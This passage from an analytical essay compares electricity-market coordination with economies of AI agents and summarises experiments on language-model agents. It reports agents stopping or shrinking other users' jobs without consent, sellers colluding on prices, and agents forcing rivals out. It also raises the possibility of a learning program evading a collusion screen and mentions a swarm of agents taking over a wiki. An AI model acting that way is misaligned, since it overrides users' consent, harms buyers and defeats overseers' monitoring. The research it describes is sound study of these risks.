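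Machine learning can combine many signs of collusion, but it usually needs past cases where collusion was established, and electricity markets offer few. Researchers have trained a program on construction cartels in Switzerland and tested it on cartels in Japan, and the other way round. How well this worked depended on the algorithm. Brown and colleagues consider screens most reliable when they rest on a model of the particular industry or on past conspiracies in it. Eschenbaum's test of Australian batteries rests on an industry model.

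An investigation can lead to fines or to changes in market rules. Italy fined three generators in 2012 for colluding over services that help the operator run the grid. In Alberta, the market's monitor alleged in 2013 that generators were shaping their bids to reveal their identities and send signals to rivals. The province eventually restricted the information the market publishes. Both cases concern firms rather than learning software, but Alberta's remedy would apply to software too, because a program can't react to rivals' bids without data on them.

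Firms that know about a screen may also adapt to it. A learning program could do so without anyone intending it to. If its owner penalised it whenever the screen raised an alarm, it would learn to avoid alarms, perhaps by varying its bids more while keeping the average price just as high.

### Operators that learn

Most central remedies use fixed formulas, and agents can learn the weak points of these formulas over time. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets*, Levy, Segev and colleagues (2026) let the operator learn too, in a simulated market with independent participants and a growing share of renewable power. The operator learns a strategy for setting prices and scheduling plants that aims to cut costs, keep the grid stable and align the participants' incentives.

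The paper tests the method in simulated scenarios of increasing complexity and reports that it captures the changing, decentralised nature of modern markets. The method is therefore a promising way to try out rules before using them, but these results are not evidence that a learned operator could run a real grid safely.

An error is more serious when the operator is the one learning, because a wrong price can misdirect every battery that follows it, while a battery that learns the wrong response misplaces only 5 MW. The participants would also keep adapting, so a strategy that worked against last year's bidders might fail against this year's. The operator could reduce the danger by rejecting any of the learned strategy's plans that fail the N-1 check. A bad plan would then mostly waste money, as long as the check used the right list of possible failures.

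### Prices or central control?

| | Prices and information | Central limits and orders |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Batteries respond within seconds, but to data that may be minutes old | Automatic reserves receive a new target every 4 seconds and need up to 5 minutes; investigations can take years |
| Information | The operator needs the total imbalance, and firms know their own costs | The operator needs the state of the network and reliable data from each agent |
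| Cost | Often uses cheaper equipment, but overshoots add costs | Requires contracts, metering and communication, and can leave capacity idle |
| Gaming | Firms can push the imbalance price up and profit from it | Firms can misreport their costs or inflate reference levels |
| Single point of failure | A shared data feed or software supplier | The operator's model, software and communications |
| Evidence | Belgian and Dutch experience, plus simulations | Long use of N-1 dispatch, and bid data from two US markets; little for newer methods |

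The fullest practical comparison concerns balancing. Some European operators act early, starting slower plants before an imbalance appears and expecting firms to stay on schedule. Others wait until close to real time and encourage firms to help. CEA's *Dealing with renewables integration* (2025) uses France as an example of the first approach and Belgium as an example of the second. Elia, Belgium's operator, compared balancing models in a May 2025 report, and Tolstrup and colleagues summarise its case for giving prices a large role.

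Until the end of 2011, Belgium used two imbalance prices. A firm that delivered too much during a shortage received only 92% of the market price, so it would have earned more by selling the energy in advance. In extreme conditions, firms that had been helping often returned to their schedules, which made the imbalance worse. By late 2011, the imbalance left over after balancing had a standard deviation of more than 100 MW, even though the country had only about 3,000 MW of wind and solar power. Elia, the Belgian grid operator, frequently had to ask neighbouring operators for help.

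In 2012, Elia switched to a single price that fully rewarded helping to balance the grid. Small gas-fired plants in greenhouses began to follow the published data without instruction and supplied up to 200 MW when the grid was short of power. Imbalances later returned to their 2009 level, while Belgium added 14,000 MW of renewable power to a grid with a peak demand of about 10,000 MW.

This is the best evidence for prices, because no central planner had thought of using the greenhouses. But forecasts and short-term trading also improved, so the effect of prices is hard to isolate. Elia was also judging its own model, and Bob Hebb, who co-wrote the summary, had presented the Belgian reform on Elia's behalf in 2017.

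Voluntary responses to prices, however, may not come when the grid needs them most. A firm that responds to prices can stop at any moment, whereas a reserve supplier has a contract and a target to meet. Tolstrup and colleagues therefore regard operator-controlled reserves as essential for large, fast and security-critical actions. The simulation by Bruninx and colleagues also supports this view, because adding batteries that followed the price eventually raised the operator's costs.

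Britain's grid operator, NESO, has argued for more central control over which plants run. Its *Quantitative assessment of self and central scheduling* reports significant potential benefits from planning energy and reserves together, which NESO says would require central dispatch. NESO would gain responsibilities under such a reform, so its view needs independent support. The consultancy Compass Lexecon found in a 2026 assessment for European grid operators that their balancing approaches still differ because their local systems differ.

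The choice between prices and limits also depends on what happens when the operator gets a number wrong. Suppose the 50 home batteries all charge when the price is below €100, and the transformer has room for 100 kW. If the operator sets the price at €99 instead of €101, the batteries draw 250 kW. If the operator instead sends each battery a limit that is 10% too high, they draw only 110 kW. A limit is safer where a small excess does serious damage. But if the operator knows little about what the batteries could earn elsewhere, a limit may idle the ones the grid could use best.

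Belgium now combines central control with prices. Plants above 25 MW must offer all their flexibility to Elia, while smaller ones may choose between selling reserves and following the price. Only firms with physical equipment may deviate from schedule to help, and Elia can order them back to balance. Elia is also considering limits on how fast batteries may change their output, similar to the speed limit that Dutch operators proposed and withdrew. In *Welke waarde heeft flexibiliteit vanuit het standpunt van de hoogspanningsnetbeheerder?*, a presentation for Elia, Claeys (2026) expects the need for flexibility in balancing to grow by more than 50% over the next decade. According to Elia's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026), Elia's own means of absorbing a surplus can already run short on sunny weekends with low demand, so it also relies on firms' responses to prices.

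Combining central orders with prices creates a difficulty, because the operator's orders change the prices that other agents follow. YUSO (2025), a Belgian market participant, complained that on 8 June 2025 Elia's control room had used small amounts of manual reserve to reduce a surplus, which had a large effect on the imbalance price while automatic reserves were still trading at modest prices. This is one firm's account, but the effect fits Belgium's price formula, which normally applies the more extreme of the two reserve prices to everyone. YUSO asked whether Elia had studied how a planned change in its use of reserves would affect firms' responses.

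Elia intends to build a tool that chooses how much reserve to activate after allowing for those responses. The tool's predictions will need revising whenever firms' software changes, which could be every day if the software learns.

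## What carries over to economies full of AI agents?

Others besides Elia also have to predict how other people's software will respond. People increasingly hand programming, shopping and scheduling to AI agents, mostly language models that can use tools and act without their user approving every step. When many agents share a computing budget, calendar or marketplace, as on a grid, the result depends on how their actions combine.

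*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into three groups. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that harms others, such as buyers. Batteries that overshoot resemble miscoordination, and generators that withhold supply resemble collusion. The table compares power grids and AI agent economies feature by feature.

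| Feature | On the grid | Among AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared signal that arrives late | Imbalance data a few minutes old | Status pages, queue lengths, price boards | Yes |
| Agents that ignore their combined effect | Batteries that all respond to one price | Agents that all choose the same server | Yes |
| A shared supplier | Two firms' software runs most of the Australian batteries whose supplier is known | Many users' agents can run on one model | Yes, perhaps more strongly |
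| Limits that are safe only if someone derives them from the whole | Shares of a line's capacity | Shares of a computing budget | Yes, where the total is known |
| A measurable safety variable | Frequency, which any device can read at its own socket | Usually none | Rarely |
| Fixed laws for how actions combine | Operators can calculate power flows | Nobody can list every way that code and messages combine | No |
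| Metered, identified participants | Every connection belongs to a responsible party | Almost anyone can start an agent | Only on some platforms |
| A narrow set of actions | Change power output or a bid | Almost anything software can do | No |
| An operator with authority | Can order plants to change their output | Sometimes a platform owner, often nobody | Sometimes |
| Conversation between agents | Rare, and risky under competition law | Easy and cheap | New |

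### Crowding onto one server

The closest experimental parallel to the Dutch swings is a simulation of computer servers rather than a power grid. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 language-model agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. Each agent had instructions to get its own job done.

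In one test, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose server A, which processed six jobs. The ten unsuccessful agents all switched to server B, which processed two, and the remaining eight went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the request counts, unsuccessful agents mostly tried A again and the jobs finished sooner.

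In another test, A had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. Nine agents had one round left before their deadline, and the researchers showed them that a request to A had just succeeded. Four of the five models then sent nearly every request to A. Typically A processed six jobs, B processed none and three jobs missed the deadline. Sending seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have had a two-in-three chance of success at A and certain success at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

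Even without talking to each other, the agents could have done better by choosing at random. If each had picked A with a probability of 0.74, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time when told that nine agents were competing.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's instructions without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

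| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The researchers used the same set of prompts for the last two columns and changed only how they were grouped. The overall share of requests going to each server also hardly changed. Testing these agents one at a time would therefore have shown no difference between the two arrangements, even though one completed far more work. This is direct evidence that checking agents separately can miss a collective failure.

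The remedy resembles the random delay on British car chargers, but it did not work for every model. Haiku agents chose server A regardless of the number they received. They spread out only when the instructions assigned each number to a server, and the average then rose to 7.46.

Crowding also did no harm when capacity was plentiful. With six jobs waiting instead of nine, or two rounds left instead of one, sending everyone to A lost nothing. Similarly, the simulated Belgian batteries raised the operator's costs only once the fleet had grown larger than the imbalances it was responding to.

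Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) attributes failures of this kind to the agents' similarity. When 30 agents began the same programming project at once, 18 of them chose the same name for their copy of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue each wrote a program that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. These are striking cases rather than measured rates, and the agents had the same model and similar instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because their users give them different backgrounds.

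### One agent each, or one for everyone

Ezaki's agents could not talk or make plans together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) let agents do both. They compared a coordinator, one agent acting for a whole group of people, with a team that had one agent per person. They tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings.

In the setting most like a shared power line, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The budget is too small for all their jobs, which differ in importance. The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result.

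| Model | Coordinator | Team that can talk | Team that cannot talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The teams' main problem was that many agents did nothing. As the teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Dutch and Belgian batteries had failed in the opposite way, overshooting because they all responded at once.

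GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because at least one agent was setting priorities. Most users would want a per-agent rule against interfering with other people's jobs, but that rule doesn't settle who decides which jobs to drop.

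Paliskara and colleagues filled that gap by adding a team lead, an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Every version with a lead did better than the leaderless team. When they also instructed the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but larger teams did not.

The same remedy failed when people's assistants edited a shared food order or travel booking, because the problem was old information rather than a lack of authority. One person had a particular request, and other agents had nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the order. But the message was in that agent's working context when it ordered in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues repeated Opus 5 runs that had gone wrong. The request was honoured in 47% of the repeats when only a lead agent could place the order, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. It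 was honoured in 73% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

Rules for each agent were enough in a clinic with a full calendar, without a lead or a block. Agents for 17 to 52 callers had to fit urgent patients in by moving routine appointments. Three extra instructions to every agent, including one against offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3%. However, the researchers wrote the instructions for this clinic, where agents had tended to send urgent patients elsewhere or book them too late.

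A coordinator sees every request, while each team member starts with only its own user's, so some of the gap between them comes from missing information rather than a failure to cooperate. But in 80% of the clinic cases where facts arrived piecemeal and the team missed the deadline, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had every relevant fact.

### Whose job is safety?

A team of agents can do worse than one agent even without competing users. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), every agent worked towards the same goals. A manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

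Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 had sepsis, no program could meet both goals. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. The standard was the choice made by a single agent running on the same model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But in a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other four models. Neither a model's ability nor its behaviour when working alone predicted how a team would do.

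Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers in a team kept to their own part and were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to repair it if they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task.

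That figure deserves some caution. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome. This may have influenced its labels, even though it had to support them with quotations. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

The tests of remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed one feature of the team at a time:

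| Change to the team | Effect in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close the gap |
| Every programmer is responsible for the safety of the whole program | Did not close the gap |
| Group chat | Helped partly with two models |
| Manager writes down the safety requirements first | Modest and inconsistent help |
| One programmer is safety lead and may change any file | Closed much of the gap, but not with every model |
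| Safety lead and written requirements together | Reached the single agent's level |

Making every agent responsible is a per-agent rule, and it failed where giving one agent both the duty and the power to act succeeded. Grid operators hold a similar position, since they watch the whole system and can change what others produce. Giving one agent both duty and power also worked in the recommender task, except that Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short. However, all the models came from one company, and the programmers had no reason to resist the lead, as an agent working for a rival firm would.

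### When agents can talk

Lips and Lens suggested that battery firms could avoid overreacting by taking turns, which would require them to communicate. Experiments with language models show that the benefit would be hard to predict. When a team of Opus 5 agents shared a token budget, talking raised its performance from 7% to 30% of the best result. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, succeeding in 81% of cases compared with 69.5% with them, perhaps because they could still read one another's notes on each patient.

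Groups of agents also make poor use of what their members know. In an experiment by Anthropic, four agents each held part of the evidence for a decision, and the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option. With most models, groups chose correctly in 17–36% of cases, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, so this weakness may fade as models improve.

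Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, but even without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Banning messages would therefore not have prevented the price matching, which supports Alberta's decision to restrict what its electricity market publishes about bids.

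A public record of trades can keep a price high even after the sellers have forgotten how it arose. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), five sellers running on GPT-6 Luna could chat while a simulated chief executive pressed them for higher margins. After 20 trading hours, the researchers removed the pressure in some sessions, and in others they both removed it and wiped the sellers' memories. The price stayed the same in all of these sessions for the remaining ten hours. Sellers without memories read the record of past trades and copied it. However, each seller had only one item to sell per hour, so it would have gained nothing by undercutting the others. The price might have fallen in a market with spare supply.

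Instructions against collusion have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to them. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

Checking a model before anyone uses it would miss much of this. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must examine how a firm has connected its pricing agent to the market, as well as the agent's model and instructions. The outcome also depends on the other sellers' models. In Lee's four-seller markets, two sellers running on GPT were enough to stop prices from settling, whichever model the other two used.

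The platform's own rules also affect the outcome. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated marketplace built by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), buyers' agents favoured the first offer they received, so the order in which the platform returned search results influenced who made the sale. Such rules are the counterpart of the imbalance price formula, and the marketplace's owner can test changes to them in simulation before making them.

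### What the grid has and open economies lack

Any battery can detect a problem on the grid within moments by measuring the grid's frequency. In the sepsis task, somebody had to run the whole program on patient data to see whether something was wrong, and the teams often didn't. No comparable measurement exists for many harms that agents could cause together, such as misleading a customer through a series of individually accurate messages.

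Grid operators can also calculate in advance what the failure of a line would do, which makes the N-1 check possible. In an economy of AI agents, two agents' programs may each pass every test and still fail together in a way nobody thought to check. The contracts that make learning agents provably safe need an accurate model of the environment, which is unlikely to exist when agents can write new programs for each other.

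Meters and public records matter just as much. Eschenbaum could test whether Australian batteries' bids protected each other's profits because the market records every bid and price. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that herding or collusion among trading agents can't be detected from any single firm's records, and that few studies have observed such agents together in a live market. Reading an agent's written reasoning can't reliably replace these records. In one study the survey describes, the model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

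Agents can come into conflict when no operator has authority over them. Anthropic gave three agents the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcing the others out, or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. A message from someone in charge could have settled the conflict at the start.

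But software can usually wait, which gives the owner of a platform remedies that no grid operator has. A grid must balance at every moment, while a server can queue a job and a shop can hold an order until an agent has read its messages.

### Is the grid too special?

A sceptic could go further and argue that many digital services lack the physical limits that cause these problems on a grid. Overshoots are dangerous on a grid because the network stores almost no energy, and generators gain market power because nobody can build a new plant or line within the hour. If a translation agent charges too much, a rival can start a thousand more copies of its own agent the same afternoon.

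Competition can also restore order, as it did among the five language-model sellers studied by Keppo and colleagues and most of the conventional learning algorithms studied by Bichler and colleagues. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites a traffic-control study in which the best result for society required decentralised competition, and a planner that controlled most of the vehicles could not achieve it.

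The harms so far also look different from anything on a grid. Cooperative AI Foundation staff noted in *New report*, their announcement of Hammond and colleagues' report, that most of the dynamics the report describes had not yet emerged. Paliskara and colleagues now cite two serious cases from 2026, the Hugging Face incident and the takeover of a public wiki by a swarm of agents. Overshoot was not the problem in either case. Grid experience offers little help with agents that organise break-ins, because grid devices such as batteries don't do this.

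These objections are convincing for markets where supply can grow quickly, but less so where many agents share a fixed capacity and learn about it late. In Ezaki's study, the servers' only physical constraint was a limit on jobs per round, and the agents still swung back and forth between them. Computing clusters, delivery slots and hospital appointments all have similar limits, at least for the next few hours.

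### Proposals and their counterparts on the grid

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing AI systems together, because developers currently test them in isolation. Tomašev and colleagues want to build "sandbox economies", which are linked digital markets for agents, with a controlled boundary between these markets and the human economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar markets as a safeguard in case human-level AI first appears as a network of less capable agents. Several of these ideas have a counterpart on the grid.

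| Proposal | Closest counterpart | Experience with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents together | Elia's plan to try out price formulas on self-learning bots | Planned |
| Register agents and verify their identity | Meters and balance responsible parties | Long use, but fines can take years |
| Allocate resources by auction | Energy and reserve auctions | Long use, with trouble when a seller is indispensable |
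| Let software check every transaction | Automatic bid checks in New York and New England | Real bids fell slightly |
| Freeze a faulty agent automatically | Automatic disconnection | Long use, but it can spread a failure |
| Hold a coordinated group liable as one body | None that is close | Untested |

Grid experience is most relevant to the proposal for an automatic freeze. Tomašev and colleagues want AI overseers to suspend a malfunctioning agent immediately and pass only the hardest cases to people. The aim is to prevent a "flash crash" in an agent economy like the one that trading programs are thought to have caused on the US stock market in 2010. A freeze is sensible when one agent fails alone, but freezing many at once could cause problems of its own. Data centres in Virginia each had good reason to disconnect to protect themselves, but they caused trouble because so many did it together.

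Suppose an overseer freezes any agent that sends more than 100 requests a minute, and an outdated status page causes 2,000 delivery agents to exceed that limit at the same time. The freeze would stop every delivery they were arranging, and their customers' other agents might then flood the remaining services with requests. The overseer could prevent this the way Germany addressed its 50.2 Hz problem, by slowing agents down gradually or giving them different thresholds instead of stopping them all at once.

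Grids offer more ambiguous lessons about whether to separate an agent economy from the human one. Dutch swings disturbed the frequency in other countries because the networks are connected, which is an argument for separation. But the same connections let Germany draw power from its neighbours in June 2019. Sealing off an agent economy would keep its crises from spreading, but would also cut it off from outside help.

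Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised pilots, such as letting agents optimise the energy grid of a university campus. A campus would be a safe place to begin because it has meters, known users and somebody who can switch things off, so success there would be weak evidence about markets that have none of these. A computing cluster shared by several rival companies, each with its own agents, would be a harder and more informative test.
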